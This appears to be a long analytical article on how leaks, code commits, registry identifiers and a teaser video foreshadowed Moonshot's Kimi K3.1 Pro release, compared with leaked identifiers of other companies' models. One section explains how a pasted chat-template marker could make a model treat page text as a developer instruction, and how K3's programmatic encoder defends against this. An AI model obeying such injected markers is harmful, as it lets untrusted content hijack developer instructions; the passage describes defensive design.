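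Moonshot followed the same order with K3.1 Pro, releasing the weights on 4 November, 11 days after the announcement. Huawei's chips could run the model that day because Huawei's engineers had begun analysing it in advance, according to IT之家's *华为宣布昇腾 0 Day 支持 Kimi K3.1 Pro 推理部署，2.8 万亿级 MoE 模型能力再进阶* (2026). The SGLang change revealed the name only because it appeared five days before the announcement. The developer could have held it back until 24 October and still had 11 days to finish the work before the weights came out.

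### What a chat encoder does

A language model receives a conversation as a row of numbers, one for each token. The tokenizer converts pieces of text into these numbers, and the chat encoder determines what goes into the row and in what order.

Suppose a developer's program tells K3 to answer in one sentence, passes on a user's question about which river flows through Vienna, and sets the thinking effort to low. In outline, the encoder works like this:

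1. It writes a marker that opens the developer's instruction, then the instruction itself as tokens, then a closing marker.
2. It does the same for the question, with a marker that identifies the speaker as the user.
3. It adds the thinking effort in the form the model learned during training. The position of this step varies between models.
4. It writes a marker that opens the model's own turn.

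K3 continues the row from there with its reasoning and then its answer. The serving software uses the markers between them to put each in its own field of the API's reply. If the user then asks how long the river is, the developer's program sends the whole conversation again. Moonshot AI requires the program to include K3's earlier reasoning along with its answer. The encoder starts again from the first instruction.

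The markers are special tokens with their own IDs. If an encoder leaves one out, the server may well report no error. The model then receives a token sequence unlike anything in its training, and its answers may get worse without an obvious cause.

### Why K3 uses a program

Many models come with a text template, usually written in a language called Jinja. The software fills in the template with the conversation to produce one long text, including the markers, and the tokenizer then converts that text into tokens. By then it may be impossible to tell a marker that the template inserted from the same characters in something the user pasted. If a user asks for a summary of a web page that contains the marker for a developer's instruction, the model could mistake the next line of the page for an instruction from the developer.

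K3 has no such template. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* explains that a Python program builds the row of tokens directly. The program receives each piece of the conversation separately, so it can reserve the special numbers for its own markers and treat a pasted marker as ordinary text. A comment in vLLM's source code for K3 gives this as the reason for producing tokens immediately instead of passing on finished text.

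A program can also handle tasks that are awkward to do in a template. For example, K3 might call an outside tool for the weather in Vienna and then in Graz, and the result for Graz might arrive first. vLLM's code puts the results back in the order of K3's calls before encoding them. If it cannot match every result to a call, it leaves them all in the order they arrived.

The drawback is that developers working in other programming languages may have to write their own version, because their software cannot simply load a Python program. That version has to produce exactly the same numbers as Moonshot's. vLLM has one version in Python and another in Rust.

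### The commit of 19 October

A commit is a saved set of changes to a program's code, and anyone can read SGLang's commits on GitHub. IT之家 reported that this one added K3.1's chat format to an experimental router, the component that distributes incoming requests among servers. The commit included 107 test cases for the conversation format, tool calls and image input, but none measured the quality of K3.1's answers. Tests like these typically run the encoder on a fixed conversation and compare the output with the correct sequence of tokens.

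IT之家 took the technical details from two other accounts of the commit. The Chinese technology publisher 智猩猩 found that K3.1 had the same tokenizer file and 16 special tokens as K3. It also found that K3.1 accepted a medium thinking effort in addition to K3's low, high and max, while the router's default remained max.

Medium was the most informative detail so far because, unlike with the settings reported in September, nobody could have obtained it by copying K3's.

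It also conflicted with the 23 September strings, which listed only low, high and max for K3.1. Moonshot may have added medium in the meantime, or the September entry may have been a renamed copy of K3's.

The chat encoder needs the effort level for the third step in the example above. vLLM's code for K3 also passes the thinking settings to the encoder along with the messages. But an encoder can accept a level that customers never get. Kimi Code was already changing medium to high for K3, and Moonshot could have done the same for K3.1. IT之家 wrote only that K3.1 would have four levels if SGLang's code reflected the finished product.

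In the other account, OrcaRouter pointed out that the commit referred to a specific revision of "moonshotai/Kimi-K3.1", which is the address of a repository, or folder of model files, on Hugging Face. The site gives each saved version of a repository its own identifier so that software can fetch exactly that version. A made-up identifier would be useless in working code, so Moonshot had very probably created a K3.1 repository and put files in it, though the repository was not public.

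The repository may not have held a finished model. The tests required little more than the tokenizer and the chat format rules, a few megabytes of files that Moonshot could have uploaded long before the weights. The repository's name wasn't final either. Moonshot's download page for the released model is at "moonshotai/Kimi-K3.1-Pro".

The identical tokenizer suggests that K3.1 was K3 with further training. A model learns a separate set of values for each token number, so changing the tokenizer discards part of what the model has learned. But Moonshot could also have trained a new network from scratch with the old tokenizer, and the commit would have looked the same.

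An outsider could not learn anything about K3.1's quality, size or price from the encoder, because it finishes before the network starts and the row of numbers it produces can go into a network of any size. K3.1 Pro differed from K3 inside the network by adding sparse attention, in which the model uses only some of the earlier tokens when it processes a new one. The code that runs the network has to support sparse attention, which comes first in vLLM's summary of its support for K3.1 Pro. A leaked commit to SGLang's code for running the network would therefore have revealed much more.

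The commit was stronger evidence that K3.1 existed than anything from September. Readers could look up its title on GitHub and read the code rather than trust a screenshot, and the code came from SGLang, a project that had worked with Moonshot on K3. However, anyone can propose a change to SGLang, and IT之家 does not say who wrote this one or whether the project's maintainers had accepted it.

### "make3d" and "OK_COMPUTER_SWARM"

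In its 23 October article, IT之家 also mentioned two strings from the front end of Kimi's products, but did not say who found them or when. It interpreted "make3d" as the entry point to a tool for creating 3D content and "OK_COMPUTER_SWARM" as a label for several agents working together. Moonshot had not confirmed either.

"OK_COMPUTER_SWARM" combines two names older than K3. OK Computer was Kimi's agent mode in 2025, and Dev Tools Blog's *OK Computer* (2025) describes how it built websites, slide decks and dashboards from a written request. Agent Swarm arrived with K2.5, as Moonshot's Kimi Team reported in *Kimi K2.5* (2026). Programmers often keep an old product name in their code after the company stops using it in marketing, since customers never see the code. The string was probably just an internal name for Moonshot's existing swarm mode.

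The string "make3d" was more useful. The listed uses of K2.6 Agent did not include 3D models, and Moonshot launched a feature called 3D Make together with K3.1 Pro. But the string itself did not connect the tool to K3.1, and Moonshot could have added the tool to the site using K3. IT之家 made the connection, and the timing of the launch supported it.

### The video of 23 October

On 23 October, Moonshot posted a 24-second video on X and on WeChat's video channel, according to 鞭牛士's *Kimi K3.1要来了！月之暗面发布预热视频* (2026). It shows an old computer running Kimi Code, with the line "Model: Kimi K3.1" in the top left corner of the screen. 三言科技's *月之暗面放出预热视频，Kimi K3.1大模型即将登场* (2026) adds that the model writes code for a complex 3D scene with Three.js, a library for drawing 3D graphics in a web browser. The video was out by 15:04, when the news portal Sina carried that report.

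This was the company's first public sign of K3.1, which had until then been known only through leaks. 鞭牛士 nevertheless wrote that Moonshot "appeared" to be about to launch K3.1 and credited observant users with spotting the line on the screen, as if Moonshot had left it there by accident.

The video showed that Moonshot was calling a model K3.1, so the identifier "kimi-k3-1" was much more likely to mean K3.1 than a first variant of K3. The 3D scene also fitted the earlier find "make3d". But no report describes effort levels, a context window or a price in the video, and a staged scene on an old monitor is poor evidence of what a model can do. IT之家 took the use of Kimi Code as a sign that programming would be central to the update, a reasonable guess about how Moonshot would market it.

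Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in the early hours of the next day. People who waited for an official sign had less than a day's notice, compared with five days for readers of the SGLang commit and 26 days for those who had heard about the registry identifier.

In its article on the video, IT之家 called that identifier the earliest sign of K3.1, although the site had reported the "k3d1-agent" strings on 24 September, four days before the identifier surfaced. By leaving out those strings, the article also hid a conflict over effort levels. It said K3.1 might have four, but IT之家 had listed three a month earlier.

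## What the release of 24 October confirmed and contradicted

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro before dawn on 24 October 2026, Beijing time. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) covered the launch at 02:19. It was still 23 October in Europe and America, so some reports give that date.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls the model the first in a new K3.1 series. A faster version, K3.1 Pro Highspeed, went on sale the same day, and the company released the weights on 4 November.

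K3.1 Pro is K3 with more post-training, which trains a model on particular tasks after it has learned from a huge body of text. Both models have 2.8 trillion parameters. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) gives K3.1 Pro's size as 3 trillion, but Moonshot uses the round label "3T-class" for K3 too.

The table below sets each leaked claim against the release.

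| Sign | Claim about K3.1 | Outcome | Already true of K3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post of 26 July | Faster inference | True of Highspeed, unclear for the standard version | Does not apply |
| Post of 26 July | Better token efficiency, fewer wasted reasoning steps | No good evidence for it | Does not apply |
| Post of 26 July | Better than Claude Opus 5 on some tasks | Almost certainly correct | Unclear |
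| Post of 26 July | Open weights | Correct | Yes |
| Strings of 23 September | The name K3.1 | Correct except for "Pro" | No |
| Strings of 23 September | Low, high and max effort | Correct | Yes |
| Strings of 23 September | Window of up to 1 million tokens | Correct | Yes |
| Strings of 23 September | Agent and swarm modes | No sign of anything new | Moonshot already offered both |
| Wccftech, 23 September | Release in October | Correct | Does not apply |
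| Registry, 28 September | Identifier "kimi-k3-1" | Customers use "kimi-k3.1-pro" | No |
| Preview page, 28 September | Window of 1 million tokens | Correct | Yes |
| Preview page, 28 September | Same price as K3 | Wrong, about 50% too high | Yes |
| SGLang commit, 19 October | A medium effort level | Missing from Moonshot's documentation | No |
| Front-end string, by 23 October | A 3D tool ("make3d") | Correct | No |
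| Video, 23 October | The name K3.1 | Correct except for "Pro" | No |

Most of the correct claims were already true of K3. Someone who knew only the name in September could have guessed that K3.1 would keep all of K3's specifications. That guess would have been right about the context window, the effort levels and the open weights and, like the leaks, wrong about the price. The leaked settings and features were more accurate than this guess only about the 3D tool, and the SGLang commit was less accurate about the effort levels.

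### The window, the modes and the 3D tool

On 4 December, Moonshot AI's *Model Pricing* listed a context window of 1,048,576 tokens for every model in the K3 series. The "1 million" in the September reports was therefore accurate.

The agent and swarm modes are harder to judge, because nobody had said what would be different about them. Agent Swarm was already an established product, and *Kimi K2.5* had reported that it finished work up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. IT之家's report on the launch lists neither mode among the new features. On 27 November, a test version of Kimi Code gained a setting for starting sessions in swarm mode, according to Releasebot's *Kimi Release Notes* (2026), but the entry does not connect the setting to K3.1.

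"make3d" was the most useful of the leaked feature names. Moonshot launched 3D Make on its website and in its app together with K3.1 Pro. It lets users view and edit 3D models, download them for 3D printing, or export them as videos. Moonshot also presented 3D creation as one of the model's main improvements, which supports IT之家's guess that the string was linked to K3.1.

### The medium effort level

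Medium, the only leaked setting that K3 lacked, does not appear in Moonshot's documentation. On 29 November, a Moonshot AI guide that names kimi-k3.1-pro listed low, high and max for the K3 series, with max as the default.

One early user, Willison (2026), gives a different list in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*: low, medium and max. "Medium" is probably a slip for "high", because Willison also ran K3 on "those three reasoning levels" for comparison, and K3 had no documented medium level. On 9 October, two weeks before the launch, Moonshot AI still gave K3's levels as low, high and max. Alternatively, the API may accept "medium" and silently use another level, as Kimi Code does. In both cases customers have three levels to choose from, not four.

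The SGLang code may still be accurate about the model itself. Moonshot may have trained K3.1 Pro to respond to a medium setting and then left that setting out of its own API. If so, a company that hosts the downloaded weights with SGLang could offer it. Or the programmer may have added medium so that requests in the format of other companies' APIs would work.

The commit was much better evidence than the September strings that K3.1 existed, yet the strings gave the correct list of levels.

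### July's claims about speed, tokens and Claude

@Mr_Salio had written in July that K3.1 would be faster. Highspeed is two to three times as fast as the standard K3.1 Pro and costs twice as much. Moonshot says it is just as capable. Moonshot already sold a fast version of an earlier model as kimi-k2.7-code-highspeed, so a fast version of K3.1 was not hard to predict.

Artificial Analysis measured the standard version at 77 output tokens per second at launch, slightly below the average of 81 for comparable models. At that rate, a 5,000-token answer takes about 65 seconds, compared with 22 to 32 seconds on Highspeed. This doesn't show whether K3.1 Pro is faster than K3, because a hosted model's speed depends on the hardware and on how many customers share it. A fair test would need to run both models under the same conditions.

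The claim about token efficiency looks weaker. Artificial Analysis counted 150 million output tokens when it ran K3.1 Pro through its index, a collection of benchmarks, and described the model as very verbose. The median for comparable models was 87 million. The Decoder had reported about 132 million for K3 in July. The two totals suggest that K3.1 Pro writes about 14% more text than K3:

150 / 132 ≈ 1.14

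But Artificial Analysis had changed the index in the meantime, running K3 on nine tests and K3.1 Pro on ten. K3 averaged 14.7 million tokens per test and K3.1 Pro averaged 15 million, only 2% more, and the sets of tests differed. The newer version of the index also seems to be harder, since K3.1 Pro scored 55 on it and K3 had scored 57 on the older one. Harder problems usually take more reasoning, whichever model solves them.

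So the 14% is not a valid comparison of the two models, and it doesn't refute @Mr_Salio. K3.1 Pro might need fewer tokens than K3 for the same problems, but these figures can't show whether it does. The Decoder could properly compare K3 with its predecessor, K2.6, because both had taken the same nine tests, and it found that K3 used 21% fewer tokens.

The claim about Claude Opus 5 was almost certain to come true. In the results that IT之家 published with the weights, K3.1 Pro beats even the newer Opus 5.5 on several benchmarks, including SWE Marathon, a test of long programming tasks, where it scores 51.7 to Opus 5.5's 46.3. It loses by 31.5 to 65.0 on Program Bench, another programming test.

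### What the wrong price would have cost

The preview page of 28 September listed K3.1 at the same price as K3, but Moonshot charges about a third less for K3.1 Pro. The table shows the prices in yuan per million tokens, and the last row gives the cost of a job with 1 billion uncached input tokens and 100 million output tokens.

| | K3 | K3.1 Pro | K3.1 Pro Highspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncached input | 20 | 13 | 26 |
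| Cached input | 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Output | 100 | 68 | 136 |
| Cost of the job | 30,000 | 19,800 | 39,600 |

A job of this size might be summarizing 100,000 documents of about 10,000 tokens each, with 1,000 tokens per summary. On K3, the input costs 20,000 yuan (1,000 million tokens at 20 yuan per million) and the output costs 10,000 yuan (100 million tokens at 100 yuan per million). On K3.1 Pro, they cost 13,000 and 6,800 yuan. The total is 10,200 yuan, or 34%, lower than the preview page implied.

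Input became 35% cheaper, whether cached or not, and output 32% cheaper. A customer who sends and receives the same number of tokens as before therefore saves between 32% and 35%, whatever the job, excluding the separate charge for writing text into the cache. Exame's *Kimi K3.1 Pro chega com foco em programação e API mais barata* (2026) calculated a saving of about 33% for customers who pay in dollars.

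Even if K3.1 Pro did write 14% more text, or 114 million output tokens, the job would cost 20,752 yuan, 31% less than on K3. K3.1 Pro would have to write two and a half times as much text as K3 for the two bills to be equal.

Highspeed, however, costs 32% more than K3 for this job, so a customer who wanted the faster inference from the July list got no discount.

The wrong price could have misled a company with no deadline that was deciding on 28 September whether to run the job on K3 or wait for K3.1. At the price on the preview page, waiting would have saved nothing. A company that relied on that price and used K3 paid 10,200 yuan more than it would have paid 26 days later. IT之家's remark that the price might be a placeholder was therefore more useful to such a company than the price itself.

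### How much notice each sign gave

Outsiders could call K3.1 Pro through the API from 24 October and run it on their own machines from 4 November. The table gives the number of days to each date.

| Sign | Date | Days before the API release | Days before the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Kimi K3.1 Leak" post | 26 July | 90 | 101 |
| Configuration strings | 23 September | 31 | 42 |
| "kimi-k3-1" and the preview page | 28 September | 26 | 37 |
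| SGLang commit | 19 October | 5 | 16 |
| Teaser video | 23 October | 1 | 12 |

These figures are available only in hindsight. On 28 September, the only indication of a release date was Wccftech's forecast of October, which meant a wait of between 3 and 33 days. The 90-day figure for the July post is the least meaningful in the table because the post may have been a guess.

Moonshot's documentation gave no notice during this period. On 9 October, 11 days after the identifier surfaced, its API overview still recommended kimi-k3 and called it the latest model.

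### What no sign revealed

The biggest change from K3 was the amount of post-training. Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro on hundreds of subject areas at once using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program scores the results, and training makes the more successful behaviour more likely. Moonshot says that it used substantially more computing power for this than it did for K3. The release confirmed that K3.1 was a further-trained K3, as the matching tokenizer in the SGLang commit had suggested, but a tokenizer can't show how much training a model has had.

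The gains from the training were large on some tests and modest on others. On Moonshot's own benchmark of long coding tasks, the score rose from 55.95% for K3 to 61.2%. On a business simulation, K3.1 Pro scored 37.8, about 4.2 times K3's score. The fall in false statements from 23.4% to 8.3% was also large, but Moonshot had chosen questions on which models tend to fail, so neither rate is typical of everyday use.

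Agent Arena, a ranking from outside the company, estimates how much better or worse than average each model does in people's real work with AI agents. IT之家 reports that over more than 17,500 sessions, K3.1 Pro scored 5.1% above average, compared with 0.9% for K3. Its largest gain was in running commands on a computer without errors, where K3 had been 4.5% below average and K3.1 Pro was 7.9% above.

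Moonshot had also replaced some of K3's full-attention layers with sparse attention. A full-attention layer compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the last token of a 1-million-token text requires about a million comparisons in every such layer. Sparse attention needs far fewer, so long inputs cost less to process. This may be one reason for the lower price, but Moonshot could also have cut the price to compete with other companies.

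IT之家 reported that Huawei's engineers had to add support for the new layers before the model could run on the company's chips. Anyone planning to host K3.1 would therefore have wanted to know in September that it used sparse attention. The context window, the only technical figure on the preview page, was the same with and without sparse attention.

In the last major change, Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the training data and reinforcement-learning tasks because it did not want to publish weights that would advance the frontier of what AI can do in cyberattacks, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *月之暗面发布K3模型首个重大升级 降低网络攻击能力*. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version trained with that material scored 90.5%.

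K3.1 Pro still did better than K3 in this area, as UA.News' *Moonshot curbed the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro* points out. That is plausible, since Moonshot started from a finished K3 and could filter only the data used in later training. Training in writing and debugging ordinary programs also helps a model find flaws in them. The decision to filter that data would have mattered more to a security company waiting for K3.1 than anything in the leaks, but an identifier or a price list could not have revealed it.

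### Which model "kimi-k3-1" was

Developers request the released models as kimi-k3.1-pro and kimi-k3.1-pro-highspeed. Both names use a dot, like Moonshot's other point releases, where kimi-k3-1 had a hyphen. They also add "pro", which appeared in none of the earlier signs. IT之家's launch report does not explain what happened to kimi-k3-1.

"kimi-k3-1" was most likely a working name for K3.1 Pro. The SGLang commit of 19 October referred to a repository called "Kimi-K3.1", and the video posted the day before the release showed "Model: Kimi K3.1". Moonshot was evidently still leaving "Pro" out of the name shortly before launch, and an engineer making a registry entry in September would have had even less reason to include it.

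The identifier could also have belonged to a plain K3.1. Moonshot describes Pro as the first of a series, which implies that it plans others, and the label "Pro" makes most sense if a model without it exists or is coming. No plain K3.1 had appeared by early December. Highspeed doesn't count, because Moonshot presents it as the same model at a higher speed. Its price page of 4 December lists only kimi-k3.1-pro and kimi-k3 from the series, and Releasebot's entries for 26 to 30 November list no other K3.1 model.

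Neither source is conclusive. The price page names the two models in a note about discounted batch processing, but that note omits Highspeed, which was already on sale, so a plain K3.1 could be missing for the same reason. However, a new general model would normally get an announcement. If kimi-k3-1 was a separate model that already worked in September, when developers reported that they could call it, Moonshot would have been holding it back for 67 days by 4 December.

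Moonshot may still release a plain K3.1. It intends to retire all its K2 models by the end of December, which will leave the K3 series to serve the customers who now use them. A smaller or cheaper K3.1 would suit some of those customers. It could be named "kimi-k3.1" and still be unrelated to the September entry.

The third possibility, that the name was an alias for K3, is compatible with the first, because the name could have pointed to K3 in September and to K3.1 Pro later. The release makes it likely that the name was meant for K3.1 Pro, but it does not show which model answered the developers' requests on 28 September.

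## How identifiers of other unreleased models turned out

Moonshot released K3.1 Pro 26 days after the discovery of "kimi-k3-1", under nearly the expected name. Developers also found names of unreleased models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Anthropic in 2025 and 2026, but the results were less consistent. In the table, days run from the discovery of the identifier or, where marked with an asterisk, from the date in the identifier.

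| String | Where it appeared | What people expected | What the company released | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-reasoning-alpha-2025-07-13 | A biosecurity benchmark's code | GPT-5 soon | GPT-5 | 25* |
| gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | Hugging Face | Open models within hours | Both, under those names | A few |
| MODEL1 | DeepSeek's public code | DeepSeek V4 in mid-February | DeepSeek V4 in late April | 93 |
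| claude-sonnet-5@20260203 | An error log from Google's cloud | Claude Sonnet 5 in early February | Claude Sonnet 4.6, then Sonnet 5 | 14* and 147* |
| claude-mythos-1-preview | Anthropic's coding and security tools | Wider access to "Mythos 1" | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 17 |

### GPT-5 and gpt-oss

The GPT-5 string appeared in July 2025 in a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code. TestingCatalog reported that the project was the Biosec Benchmark, which tests how well AI models can identify and counter threats from lab-made viruses. The string contained a build date and the word "alpha", which usually means an early test version. Someone who adds a model to a benchmark normally wants to run it, so OpenAI probably had a working version by then. A name in a registry is weaker evidence that a working version exists.

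OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) is dated 7 August, 25 days after the 13 July date in the string. Readers had less notice than that, because the string surfaced some days after 13 July. They also had less need of the string, because Tibor Blaho, who found it, had shared a post a few hours earlier in which an OpenAI researcher said the company would release GPT-5 soon (BGR, *ChatGPT's Next Big Upgrade Is Coming Soon*).

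The word "reasoning" in the identifier was accurate for developers using the API but could have misled ChatGPT users. OpenAI explained at launch that GPT-5 in the API was a reasoning model, while GPT-5 in ChatGPT was a system of reasoning models, non-reasoning models and a router that chose between them.

The gpt-oss names appeared shortly before OpenAI released its two open-weight models under those names. TAO Daily's *Leak suggests OpenAI’s open-source AI model release is imminent* describes screenshots of repositories called "yofo-deepcurrent/gpt-oss-120b" and "yofo-wildflower/gpt-oss-20b". The repositories had since been deleted, but OpenAI team members belonged to the accounts that had hosted them. A configuration file had also leaked.

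The parts after the slash matched the released models' names exactly. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) appeared on 5 August. In a sample conversation in the launch post, a user tells gpt-oss-120b that details about it leaked in the last couple of days, then asks it to work out how many experts it has per layer. TAO Daily's forecast of a release within hours was therefore probably a few days too early.

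### MODEL1 in DeepSeek's code

"MODEL1" appeared in January 2026 in FlashMLA, DeepSeek's public code for running part of its models efficiently on Nvidia chips. *DeepSeek reveals MODEL1 architecture in GitHub update ahead of V4* (Gülen, 2026) reports 28 mentions across 114 files. The code listed MODEL1 beside "V32", DeepSeek's label for its existing V3.2 model, so developers concluded that MODEL1 was the coming V4.

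The name MODEL1 was a placeholder, but the code around it contained technical details. A language model caches intermediate results for earlier tokens so that it does not have to recompute them for each new one. PaperAgent reported in *Inside DeepSeek’s FlashMLA Update* that MODEL1 stored this data in blocks of 576 bytes, compared with 656 for V3.2. The code also fixed the length of certain vectors at 512 numbers and had settings for a second cache, `extra_k_cache` and `extra_indices_in_kvcache`.

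Those details match V4. vLLM's code for running V4 uses FlashMLA with the same length of 512 and the same two settings. It puts the most recent tokens in the ordinary cache and a compressed version of the text in the extra one. According to vLLM, V4 keeps a window of 128 tokens uncompressed and compresses the cache for longer stretches by a factor of about 4 or 128, depending on the layer. MODEL1 was almost certainly V4, although DeepSeek had not commented on the name when Gülen wrote.

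TechNode (2026) reported the find on 21 January and mentioned earlier reports that V4 would arrive around the Lunar New Year in mid-February. DeepSeek released it on 24 April, according to SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek open-sources V4 large language model series* (2026). That was 93 days after TechNode's report and about ten weeks later than expected. The error came from the earlier reports, since nothing reported from the code contained a date. But the find made the February date look better supported than it was, much as the registry find did for K3.1's effort levels.

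Developers also guessed at V4's design from two papers DeepSeek's researchers had recently published. One described mHC, a new way of passing information between a model's layers, which V4 did use. The other described Engram, a memory in which the model looks up stored information about short sequences of tokens instead of computing it. Gülen reported that V4 was expected to include Engram, but Engram seems to have arrived only with V4.1 on 9 September.

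The evidence for that later date is good but not conclusive. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* lists Engram among six things that distinguish V4.1 from V4. The list also includes hyper-connections, the technique behind mHC, which V4 already had in some form, so Engram's place on the list doesn't prove that it was new in V4.1. However, vLLM's description of V4 at its release does not mention Engram.

Developers were therefore right about the MODEL1 features they read directly from the code, but less reliable about what they added from papers and rumours.

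### "claude-sonnet-5" and the model that came instead

At the end of January 2026, X users shared a screenshot of an error log from Vertex AI, a Google cloud service that offers Anthropic's models. The log contained the string "claude-sonnet-5@20260203". Çıtak (2026), in *Anthropic “Fennec” leak signals imminent Claude Sonnet 5 launch*, took this to mean that Claude Sonnet 5 might launch on 3 February. The article appeared a day later, on 4 February.

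Others read the number as a build date. Anthropic's existing identifiers do end in a date, as in claude-opus-4-5@20251101. But Intelligibberish's *Claude Sonnet 5 'Fennec' Spotted in Vertex AI Logs* (2026) places the screenshot on the weekend before 3 February. If that is correct, the number could not have been the date of a finished build. It may have been a planned date, or somebody may have invented the string.

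A developer named Ben Taleb Jr. used a script to test the name "claude-sonnet-5" on Vertex AI. Vertex AI returned error 403 (access forbidden) for that name and 404 for a made-up one, "claude-sonnet-99". The reports on kimi-k3-1 lacked this kind of comparison, which could reveal more on Vertex AI than on Moonshot's API, where a 404 covers both forbidden and nonexistent models.

Intelligibberish called the result the strongest evidence in the story, but the script also got a 403 for "claude-opus-4.6", with a dot, although Anthropic writes its version numbers with hyphens. Either the blog copied the name inexactly or Google's server returned 403 for a spelling that nobody had registered. If the server did that, a 403 for claude-sonnet-5 would prove little. Testing several realistic invented names, such as "claude-sonnet-4.9", would have helped to settle this.

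Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, the date of the Intelligibberish article. Gerstenhaber (2026) announced it for Google's cloud that day in *Announcing Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Vertex AI*, a post to which he later added Sonnet 4.6. TheWinCentral dates Sonnet 4.6 to 17 February. Axios' *Anthropic debuts Sonnet 5 for everyday work* (2026) reported the release of Sonnet 5 on 30 June. The names for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 had produced the same reply in the same test, but Opus 4.6 came out within days and Sonnet 5 took nearly five months.

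Anthropic may have renamed the model. WaveSpeedAI's *Claude Sonnet 5 API Watch* (2026) states, without a source, that the identifier belonged to an internal version that the company released under another name. If that version became Sonnet 4.6, the identifier appeared only about two weeks before the release, and only the name was wrong. If Anthropic instead held back a separate Sonnet 5 until June, the name was correct but the identifier was a misleading sign of when the model would be released. It is similarly unclear whether kimi-k3-1 became K3.1 Pro or belonged to a plain K3.1.

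The details people attached to the string were less reliable than the string itself. One rumour gave Sonnet 5 a score of 82.1% on SWE-Bench, a software bug-fixing test, but Intelligibberish found no independent confirmation. Another said the model would cost half as much as Opus 4.5, but the prices it gave, $7.50 and $75 per million output tokens, differ by 90%. Sonnet 4.6 launched at $15 per million output tokens, and Sonnet 5 costs $10 (Anthropic, 2026).

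WaveSpeedAI, which sells access to AI models, wrote that many articles had treated the string as a confirmed release, and that this had misled more teams than any other mistake it had heard about. A team that postponed a project in February to wait for Sonnet 5 would have waited until the summer, or about two weeks if it was willing to use any new Sonnet.

### Mythos and the problem of provisional names

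Anthropic had already announced Mythos, and was restricting access to it, when its identifier appeared. On 23 May 2026, TestingCatalog posted that "claude-mythos-1-preview" had appeared in Claude Code and Claude Security, Anthropic's tools for programming and for finding security flaws. Mint's *Why Mythos could be launching sooner than you think* suggested that more people would soon be able to use the model.

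There was reason for doubt because, as Divya (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s secretive Mythos AI appears inside Claude code, then vanishes*, Anthropic had indicated a day earlier that Mythos would stay restricted for the time being. About 40 organisations had access, and the name in the code could have been meant for them.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, 17 days after the post. The number in the string was therefore wrong, and the expectation of general access to a model called Mythos was wrong too. WaveSpeedAI lists Mythos 5 as open only to participants in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted security programme. Ordinary customers got Fable 5, a model of the same class whose name had not appeared in the reported strings.

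Anthropic suspended access to the models on 12 June, after their release (Willison, 2026), which someone watching identifiers could not have foreseen. Axios reports that the US government had asked the company to take both models down over security concerns.

Companies can still be choosing between names when they write their announcements. Drafts about Mythos leaked in March, and The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) describes two versions of the same post. One called the model Mythos and the other called it Capybara, except in a subtitle that still used "Claude Mythos". A registry entry made that week could have contained either name.

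Outsiders also invent names. After Moonshot updated K2 in September 2025, Willison (2025) reported in *Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905* seeing people online call the new version "Kimi K-2.1", a name Moonshot never used for it. Customers requested the model as kimi-k2-0905-preview, so anyone searching the company's servers for "kimi-k2.1" would have missed it.

### When Moonshot itself was the source

Before releasing that update, K2-0905, Moonshot announced a beta test in a post on the chat service Discord, then edited out the technical details. Asia Business Outlook published several of them. Aspen Choong, a member of Moonshot's growth team, had promised better coding and creative writing, fewer hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and a context window of 256,000 tokens. The new version would not have the reasoning and vision features that Moonshot was planning. The beta was limited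 to 20 users and was running late because of problems with the API.

Moonshot released the model on 5 September. ChinaZ confirmed that the context window had grown from 128,000 to 256,000 tokens and reported improvements in coding.

This context window, unlike the one reported for K3.1 in September 2026, differed from the existing model's, and a named employee had given the figure. The post also described what the update would leave out, so a developer who needed image input could stop waiting for this version. A feature missing from a partly filled configuration entry, by contrast, may only mean that an engineer has not added it yet.

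Moonshot's edit is poor evidence that the deleted figure was wrong, because a company has reason to remove an accurate detail that it did not mean to publish. The gpt-oss repositories and the references to Mythos also disappeared soon after people noticed them, and related models followed in both cases.

Where an identifier appears may be a better guide to timing than its wording. MODEL1 appeared 93 days before V4, in low-level code that DeepSeek needed long before it could offer the model to customers. The wait for GPT-5 was shorter, perhaps because its identifier appeared in a benchmark, which needs a model that can answer questions. Uploading files to Hugging Face is one of the last steps in releasing an open-weight model, and the gpt-oss repositories appeared there only days before release. The reference to a Kimi-K3.1 repository in SGLang's code, five days before K3.1 Pro, fits this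 pattern. But these are very few cases, and "claude-sonnet-5" does not fit if Anthropic did hold that model until June.

### Why famous leaks look more reliable than they are

A related release followed all five strings in the table. People remember leaks selectively, so these cases don't show that a release nearly always follows.

When a company releases a model, journalists look back for early signs of it, as IT之家 did with kimi-k3-1 the day before K3.1 Pro came out. When no release follows, an engineer deletes the test entry, nobody announces that the model is not coming, and people forget the original post. A later search for well-known leaks therefore finds mostly identifiers that did lead to a release.

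The effect can be large, as an invented example shows. If developers found 100 unfamiliar names in a year and a matching model followed within a month in 30 cases, the true rate would be 30%. If journalists later recalled 20 of those 30 successes but only 4 of the 70 failures, someone relying on press coverage would count 20 successes among 24 leaks, a rate of 83%. The bias appears whenever successes are easier to remember than failures.

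"claude-sonnet-5" received follow-up coverage because so many people had already written about it. TheWinCentral wrote about the identifier again in June, before Sonnet 5 was released, and still thought Anthropic might have abandoned the project. An obscure identifier from a smaller company would probably not have received a second article.

Loose standards for success add to the problem. Anthropic was likely to release something called Sonnet 5 eventually, so a prediction without a deadline could hardly fail. The string looks accurate if any later Sonnet 5 counts, but not if the model had to be released within a month. People who set the standard after the release can nearly always find one that the leak meets.

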